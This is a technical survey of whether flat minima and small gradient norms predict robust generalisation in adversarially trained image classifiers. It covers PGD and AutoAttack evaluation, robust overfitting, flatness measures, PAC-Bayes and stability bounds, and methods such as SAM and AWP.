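# Flat minima, gradient norms and generalisation in adversarial training

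## The hypothesis and the quantities it relies on

The flat-minimum hypothesis is the conjecture that a neural network generalises better to new data when small changes to its final weights barely raise the training loss than when they raise it steeply. The idea dates from the 1990s and was first applied to ordinary training. Researchers have since extended it to adversarial training, a method for making image classifiers resist adversarial examples. These are images that an attacker has altered very slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. A related idea treats small gradients on data outside the training set as a sign of good generalisation.

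"Flat", "gradient" and "generalise" each have several meanings in this literature, and a result for one meaning may not hold for another.

### The loss surface

A classifier with weights $w$ takes an image $x$ and gives each class a probability. The cross-entropy loss $\ell(f(x;w),y)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label $y$: close to zero for a confident right answer, large for a confident wrong one. Its average over the $n$ training images is

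$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i;w),y_i).$$

With the images fixed, $L$ depends only on the weights, so we can picture it as a surface with one horizontal dimension per weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves downhill on this surface, estimating the slope at each step from a small random batch of images. Held-out images, which are not used to fit the weights, define a second surface over the same space. The height of this second surface at the weights where SGD stops measures performance on new data.

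### Adversarial training and its attacks

Adversarial training replaces each image by the worst version of it within a fixed limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell(f(x_i+\delta_i;w),y_i).$$

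The inner problem is an attack on the current network, and the outer problem is training. The condition $\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon$ means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual limit on it is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to full brightness.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random perturbation within the limit. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any change that has gone past the limit:

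$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\ell(f(x+\delta;w),y),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big).$$

The attack then repeats this step. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) used ten steps of 2/255 each for most of its experiments. After the last step, SGD updates the weights as usual, with the gradient taken at the perturbed image.

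The case for trusting PGD is empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The perturbations it reached lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would do no better, but granted that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist where such methods rarely find them.

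Plain PGD proved less dependable for evaluating a finished network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures partly to the fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient of the loss becomes so small that rounding turns it into zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing the network's decisions. In one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, and PGD was useless until Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant.

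Their replacement, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that rescaling cannot affect. The third, FAB, is also gradient-based, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two, and the reduction exceeded 10% for 13 models.

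It is still the accepted protocol. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores classifiers with AutoAttack, and counts 98 CIFAR-10 entries at the 8/255 limit. The ten that *Auto-ART* (2026) selected range from 43.21% to 70.69% robust accuracy. The model family at the upper end of that range ranks fifth in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), so a classifier near the top of the field misclassifies about three in ten attacked test images.

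### Robust loss, robust error and the gap between them and training

Robust loss is the cross-entropy loss on perturbed images, and robust error is the share of images that the network misclassifies after perturbation. Estimating them requires different attacks. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, estimated robust loss with PGD and robust error with AutoAttack, because AutoAttack stops as soon as it finds a misclassification and does not try to maximise the loss.

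Robust loss and robust error can also move separately. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10\approx 2.3$, whereas the robust test loss of the baseline that Stutz and colleagues trained climbed to around 4. When the loss is that high, a method can lower it a good deal by making wrong answers less confident, without correcting any of them. A correlation with robust loss is therefore less important than it sounds if the robust error doesn't change.

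The robust generalisation gap is the held-out robust error minus the training robust error. Rearranged, the definition reads

$$\text{held-out robust error}=\text{training robust error}+\text{gap},$$

which is trivial but worth keeping in view. The Stutz baseline, a mid-sized residual network (ResNet-18) trained for 150 epochs, or passes through the data, misclassified 62.8% of attacked test images and 10.7% of attacked training images, a gap of 52.1 percentage points. A method could shrink that gap by learning the new images better. It could also shrink it by learning the training images worse, and then nobody would be safer.

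In the extreme case, a network with no adversarial training has a smaller robust gap than an adversarially trained one. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) puts the gap at zero without adversarial training, because accuracy under attack is close to 0% on both training and test images. It reports a gap of 58.90% for an adversarially trained network.

Robust overfitting is what happens to these quantities over time. In ordinary deep learning, practitioners train for as long as they can afford, because test performance usually keeps improving or at least does not suffer. Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training breaks this habit. On CIFAR-10 the robust test error of their network dipped to 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the training loss went on falling. The same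 happened on three other image collections:

| Dataset | Limit per pixel value | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is noisy, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last epochs. On CIFAR-10, clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, so someone who tracked only clean error would have missed the loss of robustness.

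The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch that did best on a validation set. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for validation and got a robust test error of 46.9% with a ResNet-18, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen in hindsight. They also tried penalties on weight size and two kinds of data augmentation, but none of these beat early stopping when training ran to the end. With early stopping, plain adversarial training had a robust test error of 43.2%, about level with the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer variant that trades clean accuracy against robustness. If a study compares some networks from their best epoch with others from their last, part of the difference in robustness can therefore come from when training stopped rather than from the training method.

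### Where the idea of flat minima comes from

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, gave a first short statement of the idea, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, the full one. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. Their argument for preferring such regions runs through description length. Around a solution, draw the largest box within which the network's outputs hardly change, and call half its width along the $j$-th weight $\Delta w_j$. A wide box means that one can write the weights down with few digits. Up to a constant, the number of bits needed is

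$$-\sum_j \log \Delta w_j ,$$

so a larger box gives a shorter description. By the minimum description length principle, which favors the hypothesis that one can state most briefly, the network with the larger box should overfit less.

They turned this into a training algorithm, flat-minimum search, and tested it on small problems. One was a noisy two-class task with 200 training points, on which no method can get below 9.27% error. Over ten trials, ordinary training ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while flat-minimum search ended at most 0.25 points above it. The algorithm also switched off all but one of the twenty hidden units, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from flatness and how much from the smaller network.

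The modern discussion starts with Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They wanted to know why networks generalise worse when each training step averages over a large batch. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was high both ways, but test accuracy was lower with large batches in all six cases, for instance 57.81% against 63.08% for a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-100. To measure sharpness they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss:

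$$\phi(w)=100\cdot\frac{\max_{|z_j|\le\rho(|w_j|+1)}L(w+z)-L(w)}{1+L(w)}.$$

With $\rho=10^{-3}$, the CIFAR-100 network scored about 13 after small-batch training and about 422 after large-batch training. Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the gradient estimate, which is large enough with small batches, but not with large ones, to push the weights out of a narrow minimum.

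According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) instead attributed the deficit in test accuracy to the fewer weight updates that large batches allow in the same number of epochs, and removed it by adjusting the number of updates. If that is right, too few updates could cause both sharp minima and poor test accuracy, and the Keskar tables cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

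Those tables also don't show robust overfitting. Keskar and colleagues stressed that their test accuracy did not peak and then decline, and that early stopping would not have helped. They tried adversarial training as a possible cure for the large-batch problem. In preliminary runs it narrowed the deficit but still ended in fairly sharp minima.

A simple picture usually carries the intuition. Draw the training loss as a curve over a single weight, and the held-out loss as the same curve shifted a little to one side. At the bottom of a wide valley, the shift hardly matters. At the bottom of a narrow one, the held-out curve is already high up its wall. If the curvature of the valley is $\lambda$ and the shift is $s$, the held-out loss at the training minimum exceeds the training loss by about

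$$\tfrac12\lambda s^2 .$$

A shift of 0.1 costs 0.005 at curvature 1 and 0.5 at curvature 100. Stutz and colleagues drew the same picture for robust loss.

The picture assumes that the two curves have the same shape and the same lowest value, and that the shift does not depend on how sharp the valley is. Real networks need not satisfy any of these assumptions. If flatter solutions came with larger shifts, or if the whole held-out surface were higher around a flat region than around a sharp one, the prediction could fail or even reverse.

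### Three measures of flatness

For adversarial training the relevant surface is that of the robust loss. Stutz and colleagues point out that one cannot expect flatness of the clean loss to track robustness. Write $\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;w)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta;w),y)$ for the robust loss on one example. Their average-case flatness is the mean rise in robust loss under a random change $\nu$ of the weights:

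$$F_{\mathrm{avg}}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\,\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;w+\nu)-\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;w)\Big].$$

Worst-case flatness replaces the random change by the most damaging one:

$$F_{\mathrm{max}}(w)=\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;w+\nu)-\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;w)\Big].$$

For both measures, a lower value means a flatter minimum. In every layer $l$, the change to the weights must satisfy $\|\nu^{(l)}\|_2\le\xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2$, so the largest change allowed is proportional to the norm of that layer's weights. The average-case measure derives from the "expected sharpness" that *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) studied for ordinary networks. In that paper, sharpness and the size of the weights together seemed to capture much of how those networks generalise.

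For average-case flatness, Stutz and colleagues set $\xi=0.5$ and drew ten random changes to the weights, with each layer's change at most half as long as that layer's weight vector. For worst-case flatness, they ran PGD on weights and images together, one batch at a time, and set $\xi=0.00075$, more than 600 times smaller, because the loss rises sharply after even a small step in a damaging direction. The two measures therefore describe the loss surface at very different distances from the minimum. By default, Stutz and colleagues computed both on test images, so the results already use held-out data. Predicting generalisation from training data alone would require the training-set version, which they also report for the average case.

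The oldest measure is the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ of the Hessian $H=\nabla_w^2L(w)$, the matrix of second derivatives. It is the curvature in the steepest direction. Close to a minimum, and for changes of a small fixed length $r$, it is tied to the other two by

$$\max_{\|\nu\|=r}L(w+\nu)-L(w)\approx\tfrac12 r^2\lambda_{\max},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\|\nu\|=r}L(w+\nu)-L(w)\approx\frac{r^2}{2W}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H,$$

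where $W$ is the number of weights and $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of all the eigenvalues. A surface can thus be sharp by one measure and nearly flat by another. Keskar and colleagues saw something like this: around their sharp minima the loss rose steeply only within a subspace of about 5% of the dimensions.

The Hessian has two drawbacks in this setting. Its eigenvalues change under rescalings of the weights that leave every prediction the same. Also, as *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) notes, researchers generally compute it at fixed adversarial examples. The worst perturbation of each image changes when the weights do, and keeping the old perturbation can only understate the new robust loss. A Hessian computed this way therefore tends to make the loss surface look flatter than it is.

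### What "gradient norm" can mean

Gradients are cheaper to compute than any of these, which is much of their appeal. The usual argument for using them appears in *Model-Centric Diagnostics* (2026), which approximates the weight-gradient norm near a minimum $w^*$ as

$$\|\nabla_wL(w)\|\approx\lambda_{\max}\,\|w-w^*\|$$

and treats a small norm as a sign of flatness. The gradient there is roughly $H(w-w^*)$, so the right-hand side is really an upper limit, which the norm reaches only if the weights are displaced along the steepest direction. It is also a product. A small value can mean a flat valley, or a sharp one whose bottom is very near.

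Whose gradient, then, and on what? Studies differ in at least four ways, often without comment.

The gradient may be with respect to the weights or to the input image. The input gradient has a direct link to robustness, since for small $\epsilon$

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta;w),y)\approx\ell(f(x;w),y)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(f(x;w),y)\|_1 .$$

To this approximation, the input-gradient norm is part of the robust loss, so we would expect the two to correlate. The norm can also easily be misleadingly small. The CIFAR-10 model with vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein examined had tiny input gradients because its scores were large. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that, in ordinary training, a related measure of how strongly the outputs react to the input correlates with generalisation across a wide range of networks.

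The gradient norm also depends on the data used to measure it. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the training gradient is zero, however sharp the minimum is. In the shifted-curve picture, the held-out gradient at the same point has size $\lambda s$, which grows with both the curvature and the shift, as the extra loss $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$ does. This is the best reason to look at held-out gradients. The choice of data matters for input gradients too. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) found that, for ordinary networks and clean images, the input-gradient norm on test data followed the generalisation gap in every setting, while the norm on training data failed to predict the gap for two of the architectures, VGGNet and NIN.

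The next choice is whether to measure the gradient on clean or perturbed images. Adversarial training reduces the gradient on perturbed images, so a gradient measured on clean images belongs to a different loss surface, which the training never minimised.

Finally, one can average the per-example gradients $g_i$ and take the norm, or take the norms and average those. The first can never exceed the second:

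$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i g_i\Big\|\le\frac1n\sum_i\|g_i\|.$$

If two examples have gradients of $+3$ and $-3$ for a single weight, the first method gives a norm of 0 and the second gives 3. Norms computed on batches fall in between and depend on the batch size $B$. When examples are drawn independently, the expected squared norm is that of the full mean gradient plus the variance of the per-example gradients divided by $B$. Norms from studies with different batch sizes may therefore not be comparable.

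Some studies restrict the gradient further. The example in *Model-Centric Diagnostics* uses only the last layer, where the gradient is the difference between predicted probabilities and true labels, multiplied by the layer's input features. A network that makes few confident mistakes on the held-out images will have a small gradient norm in this layer, regardless of the curvature of its loss. The norm on held-out images may therefore predict held-out error mainly because it partly measures that error.

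### Three claims to test

The hypothesis splits into three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

1. The gap claim: among adversarially trained networks, flatter minima of the robust loss go with a smaller robust generalisation gap. The shifted-curve picture speaks to this claim most directly, although it concerns the gap in loss and the claim concerns the gap in error.

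2. The error claim: flatter minima go with lower held-out robust error. Someone who wants a classifier that withstands attack needs this one. It follows from the gap claim only if training robust error does not rise as the minimum gets flatter. Stutz and colleagues, who compared many training methods, mostly used held-out robust loss as their yardstick, which is close to this claim but not identical to it.

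3. The gradient claim: smaller gradient norms on held-out data predict a smaller gap or a lower held-out robust error. A test has to specify which gradient and which of the two outcomes. It should also show that the norm predicts something that the held-out loss, available from the same images at less cost, does not already give.

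## What generalisation theory proves about flat minima

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") gives an upper bound on the held-out loss of a network with random noise in its weights, and the bound has a separate term for average-case flatness. Unlike the shifted-curve picture, the theory does not assume that the held-out loss surface is a displaced copy of the training surface. This bound is the main theoretical support for the flat-minimum hypothesis. Work on algorithmic stability, which analyses training step by step, is more informative than PAC-Bayes theory about robust overfitting but much less informative about flat minima.

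### The PAC-Bayes argument

For any loss between 0 and 1, $L(w)$ is its average over the $n$ training examples, $L_{\mathrm{new}}(w)$ is its expected value on a new example, and $\Delta(w)=L_{\mathrm{new}}(w)-L(w)$ is the gap.

If someone fixes $w$ before seeing the data, $L(w)$ is an average of $n$ independent numbers, and the gap will typically be around $1/\sqrt n$. More precisely, over random draws of the training set,

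$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{2n\Delta(w)^2}\le 2\sqrt n .$$

Trained weights depend on the data, so this inequality does not apply to them directly. The way round is to work with two probability distributions over weights. We must choose the prior $P$ before seeing the data, but the posterior $Q$ may depend on them. Since the inequality holds for every fixed $w$, it also holds on average over $P$. Markov's inequality then turns it into a statement about the one training set at hand. With probability at least $1-\tau$,

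$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{2n\Delta(w)^2}\le \frac{2\sqrt n}{\tau}.$$

A general inequality leads from $P$ to $Q$. For any function $X$ of the weights,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X]\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^X],$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. Set $X=2n\Delta(w)^2$, and use the fact that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The result is

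$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,L_{\mathrm{new}}(w)\le \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,L(w)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\tau)}{2n}} .$$

To bring in flatness, let $P$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ around zero, and $Q$ the same noise around the trained weights. The divergence between them is $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$, so with $\nu$ for the noise

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu L_{\mathrm{new}}(w+\nu)\le L(w)+\big[\mathbb{E}_\nu L(w+\nu)-L(w)\big]+\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2+\ln(2\sqrt n/\tau)}{2n}} .$$

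The bracket is average-case flatness, measured on the training data. The square root is the complexity term, which shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. A larger $\sigma$ also raises the bracket, but by less in a flat region, so a flat minimum allows a larger $\sigma$ and a smaller bound. $\sigma$ must not depend on the data either, but one can fix a grid of values in advance and choose among them, which makes the logarithm slightly larger.

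The derivation doesn't depend on what the loss measures. If the loss is 1 when some perturbation within the limit makes the network misclassify the image, and 0 otherwise, then $L$ is the training robust error. The proof is unchanged because the inner maximum is taken separately for each image, which leaves the examples independent. In practice, the attack has to be run afresh against every noisy copy of the network. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the robust loss needs a cap before the theorem covers it. If PGD replaces the exact maximum, the bound covers only the error under PGD.

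For example, with 50,000 training images, a weight norm of 30 and $\sigma=0.1$, the divergence is $900/0.02=45{,}000$ and the complexity term is $\sqrt{45{,}000/100{,}000}\approx 0.67$. If the minimum is flat enough to allow $\sigma=0.3$, the divergence falls to 5,000 and the complexity term to about 0.22. The logarithm is only about 9 at 95% confidence, so it hardly affects either result.

### What the bound leaves open

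The left-hand side is the loss of the noisy network, whereas anyone who deploys a classifier uses $w$ itself. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, start from a lemma that closes this gap by way of margins. The margin of an example is the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the highest other score. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise moves no class score by more than $\gamma/4$ on any input. Then the held-out error of the unperturbed network is at most the share of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less, plus

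$$4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(6n/\tau)}{n-1}} .$$

In the worked example, this term is about 3.8 for $\sigma=0.1$ and about 1.3 for $\sigma=0.3$. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so neither value gives a useful bound.

The worked example is also generous about the noise. Gaussian noise in $W$ weights has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt W$. A ResNet-18 has some 11 million weights, so at $\sigma=0.1$ the noise would be about 330 long, eleven times the assumed weight norm. Suppose instead that the noise is half as long as the weight vector, the upper limit in the average-case measure that Stutz and colleagues used. The weight norm then cancels, and the complexity term becomes

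$$\sqrt{W/n},$$

which is about 15 for a ResNet-18 on 50,000 images. With this prior the bound is empty for any network that has more weights than training examples and only tolerates noise of that size. Better priors can help. Farnia and colleagues cite a calculation by Dziugaite and Roy that gave an informative bound on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but that was for ordinary training.

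The complexity term depends only on $\|w\|/\sigma$. A network of norm 10 that tolerates noise of 0.1 has the same complexity term, 0.22, as a network of norm 30 that tolerates 0.3, so flatness does not determine the bound without the weight norm. Even when both are known, the network with the smaller bound may not have the lower held-out error. The theorem puts an upper limit on a flat solution's error, but a sharp solution may still have a lower error.

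### How SAM and AWP use the bound

Two training methods take their justification from this argument. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers the loss at the worst nearby weights instead of at the current ones. Foret and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020 for ordinary training, replaced the average over noise by a maximum and obtained a bound of the form

$$L_{\mathrm{new}}(w)\le \max_{\|\nu\|\le\rho}L(w+\nu)+h\big(\|w\|^2/\rho^2\big),$$

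with $h$ an increasing function. To have the unperturbed weights on the left, they assumed that random noise does not lower the held-out loss on average. SAM minimises the first term and leaves the second to an ordinary penalty on weight size. Written out, $h$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{W/n}$, so it has the same weakness as the term above.

In the same year, Wu, Xia and Wang introduced adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which applies the idea to robust loss. They set $\sigma$ in proportion to the weight norm, which makes the complexity term constant, so training can change only the bracket. They then replaced the average in the bracket with a worst case. According to *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), AWP first generates adversarial images, then searches for a weight change that raises the loss on them, and minimises the loss at the changed weights.

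Both methods depart from the theorem by using a maximum instead of an average. PAC-Bayes requires tolerance to random noise. Worst-case tolerance at the same radius would be more than enough, but real networks don't have it, so Stutz and colleagues used a far smaller radius for their worst-case measure. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether lowering worst-case sharpness within such a small radius improves robustness.

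### Spectral norms in place of measured flatness

One can also work out from the weight matrices how much noise a network is guaranteed to tolerate. Farnia and colleagues did this with spectral norms. The spectral norm $\|W_i\|_2$ of layer $i$ is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. If the inputs have length at most $B$, and the noise $U_i$ in each of $d$ layers is at most $1/d$ of that layer's spectral norm, the output moves by no more than

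$$eB\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

Farnia and colleagues chose the noise level that keeps this within the lemma's $\gamma/4$ limit, and substituted that level into the divergence. Smaller spectral norms allow more noise, which gives a smaller bound.

Under attack the output also moves for a second reason, since a change in the weights changes the adversarial image. For a one-step attack of length $\epsilon$ along the input gradient, this multiplies the main part of the complexity term by

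$$1+\frac{\epsilon}{\kappa}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|_2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the input-gradient norm at and around the data. Because $\kappa$ stands in the denominator, the bound gets worse as the smallest input gradients shrink. The attack uses only the direction of the gradient, and when the gradient is almost zero, a tiny change in the weights can turn it right round. So here small gradients count against a network.

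That factor may come more from the proof than from the networks. Jin and colleagues restate a later bound that drops it and differs from the bound for clean images only by replacing $B$ with $B+\epsilon$. Farnia and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 5% of the average image length, so for the same weights and margins the main term rises by at most 5%. But AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had a generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 of 21 percentage points after ordinary training, and of 49 points in robust accuracy after training against a multi-step attack. If the later bound describes what happens, almost all of the difference must come from larger weight norms or smaller margins.

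Farnia and colleagues then capped the spectral norm of every layer during training and compared 42 combinations of data, network and training method. AlexNet's robust test accuracy under the multi-step attack rose from 50% to 62%. An Inception network, trained against a limit per pixel value, shows what can lie behind a smaller gap:

| Inception on CIFAR-10 | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
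|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 98% | 48% | 50 points |
| Spectral norms capped | 62% | 56% | 6 points |

The gap narrowed by 44 points, of which 36 came from a worse fit to the training images and 8 from better performance on new ones. The cap improved robustness here, but the change in the gap overstates the improvement more than fivefold. Farnia and colleagues report that the cap tightened the theoretical bounds for adversarially trained AlexNets by a factor of about 100,000, which overstates the improvement far more. The cap also changes weight norms, margins and sensitivity to the input together, so the experiment cannot show that flatness caused the gain.

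In 2026, Jin and colleagues extended this line of work with a bound that allows the noise in different weights to be correlated, whereas earlier bounds treat it as independent. The resulting method penalises correlated weights during adversarial training. They estimate the correlations with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, wide in flat directions and narrow in steep ones.

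### When squared gradients equal curvature

For the cross-entropy loss there is an exact relation between the Hessian and the gradients of single examples. Write $p_w(y|x)$ for the probability that the network gives label $y$, so that $\ell=-\ln p_w(y|x)$. Differentiating twice with respect to the weights gives

$$\nabla^2\ell=\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^{\top}-\frac{\nabla^2p_w(y|x)}{p_w(y|x)} .$$

Now suppose that the labels of $x$ follow the distribution that the network itself predicts. Averaging the last term over labels gives $\sum_y\nabla^2p_w(y|x)=\nabla^2\sum_yp_w(y|x)$. The probabilities always sum to 1, so this is the second derivative of a constant and vanishes. Taking the trace of what remains,

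$$\mathrm{tr}\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2\ell]=\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2 .$$

The average squared gradient norm then equals the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues and takes much less computation. Each gradient's norm is squared before averaging, because the relation does not hold for the norm of the average gradient.

Everything rests on the assumption about labels. A model with a single weight $w$ and two labels shows what happens without it. Let the model give the first label a probability of $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$. The curvature is $p(1-p)$ whatever the true labels are. The squared gradient is $(1-p)^2$ when the first label is correct and $p^2$ when it is not. For a confident model with $p=0.99$:

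| How often the first label is correct | Mean squared gradient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 40% | 0.588 | 0.0099 |

The squared gradient and the curvature agree only in the middle row. When the model is always right, as on training data it has fitted completely, the squared gradient is 99 times smaller than the curvature. When the model is confident and mostly wrong, the squared gradient is about 59 times larger. Adversarially trained networks are closer to the last row on attacked test images, and the baseline of Stutz and colleagues misclassified most of these. A large gradient on such images mainly reflects confident errors, and the loss surface can still be quite flat.

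Adversarial training makes the assumption less plausible, even on training data. The attack perturbs each image to make the network assign a low probability to the true label, so that label is not a random draw from the network's predictions for the perturbed image. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) places a related condition on its own use of flatness, which it equates with robustness to parameter changes only approximately, and only for well-learned models.

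### Stability and the kinks in the robust loss

A PAC-Bayes bound depends on the final weights, not on how training reached them. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) objects that bounds which hold for every algorithm cannot distinguish between training algorithms. Stability analysis examines the algorithm itself. It compares the two networks that SGD produces from training sets that differ in a single example. If the expected loss on any image differs by at most $c$ between the two networks, the expected generalisation gap is at most $c$.

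In ordinary training with a convex, smooth loss, the two runs stay close. Let $a$ be the learning rate and $G$ an upper limit on the gradient norm. If $a$ is small enough, a step on a shared example never increases the distance between the two weight vectors. A step on the example that differs adds at most $2aG$ to that distance, and SGD picks that example with probability $1/n$. After $T$ steps, the expected distance is at most $2aGT/n$, which shrinks as the training set grows.

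The inner maximum spoils the argument for shared examples. Take a model that predicts $wx$, a squared-error loss, and one example with $x=1$ and $y=1$. The robust loss is

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\big(w(1+\delta)-1\big)^2=\big(|w-1|+\epsilon|w|\big)^2 .$$

As $w$ passes through zero, the worst perturbation changes sign, and the slope jumps from $-2(1+\epsilon)$ to $-2(1-\epsilon)$. Two runs with weights on either side of zero, however close, get gradients that differ by $4\epsilon$ on the same example. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) proved in general that the gradient of the robust loss can jump like this at some points, and that its smoothness depends on the constraint on the attack.

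In the same year Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, constructed a smooth, convex clean loss for which these kinks make adversarial training about as unstable as training on a loss that is not smooth at all. They also showed that late in training, once the network has fitted an image almost perfectly, the input gradient there is close to zero, so the attack has no clear direction and the updates become erratic. As in the analysis by Farnia and colleagues, very small input gradients are a bad sign here. A good guarantee can be restored with, for example, $T=n^2$ updates at a learning rate of $a=n^{-3/2}$. For 50,000 images that means 50,000 passes through the data at a learning rate of about 0.00000009, which Xing and colleagues concede is impractical. They propose adding noise to weights and images during training, so that the weights rarely sit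 on a kink.

The bound that Xing and colleagues use does not contain $\epsilon$, so it is just as pessimistic for a negligible attack as for a strong one. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, repaired this. If the weight gradient of the clean loss changes at a rate of at most $L_x$ with the input, then the jump in the robust gradient is at most $\eta=2L_x\epsilon$. In the example above, $L_x$ is 2 near $w=0$, and the formula gives exactly $4\epsilon$. A step on a shared example can now separate the runs by $a\eta$, and the gap in robust loss is at most

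$$G\Big(\eta+\frac{2G}{n}\Big)aT .$$

Only the second part falls with more data, while the first grows with the attack limit and with every step. Xiao and colleagues add the error from incomplete optimisation, which falls as $1/T$, and find that the best time to stop comes earlier when $\epsilon$ is larger. This fits robust overfitting well. They also show that weight averaging, which uses the mean of the weights along the training path, halves the bound on the gap. Their proof does not use the width of a minimum, although researchers usually credit the success of averaging to wider minima.

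In Xiao and colleagues' experiments at a fixed learning rate, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger perturbation limits $\epsilon$. The fall was nearly proportional to $T$ for small $\epsilon$ and closer to $\sqrt T$ for large $\epsilon$, a pattern they left unexplained. The older bound may help explain it. That bound grows as $aG\sqrt T$, while the newer one grows as $a\eta T$. Both are valid, so the smaller one applies, which is the newer bound until $\sqrt T=G/\eta$ and the older one after that. The changeover comes earlier for stronger attacks. This is only suggestive, because actual curves need not follow the shape of their upper bounds, and both bounds assume a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. Xiao and colleagues' bound for non-convex losses needs a learning rate that shrinks as $1/t$, unlike the schedules in their experiments.

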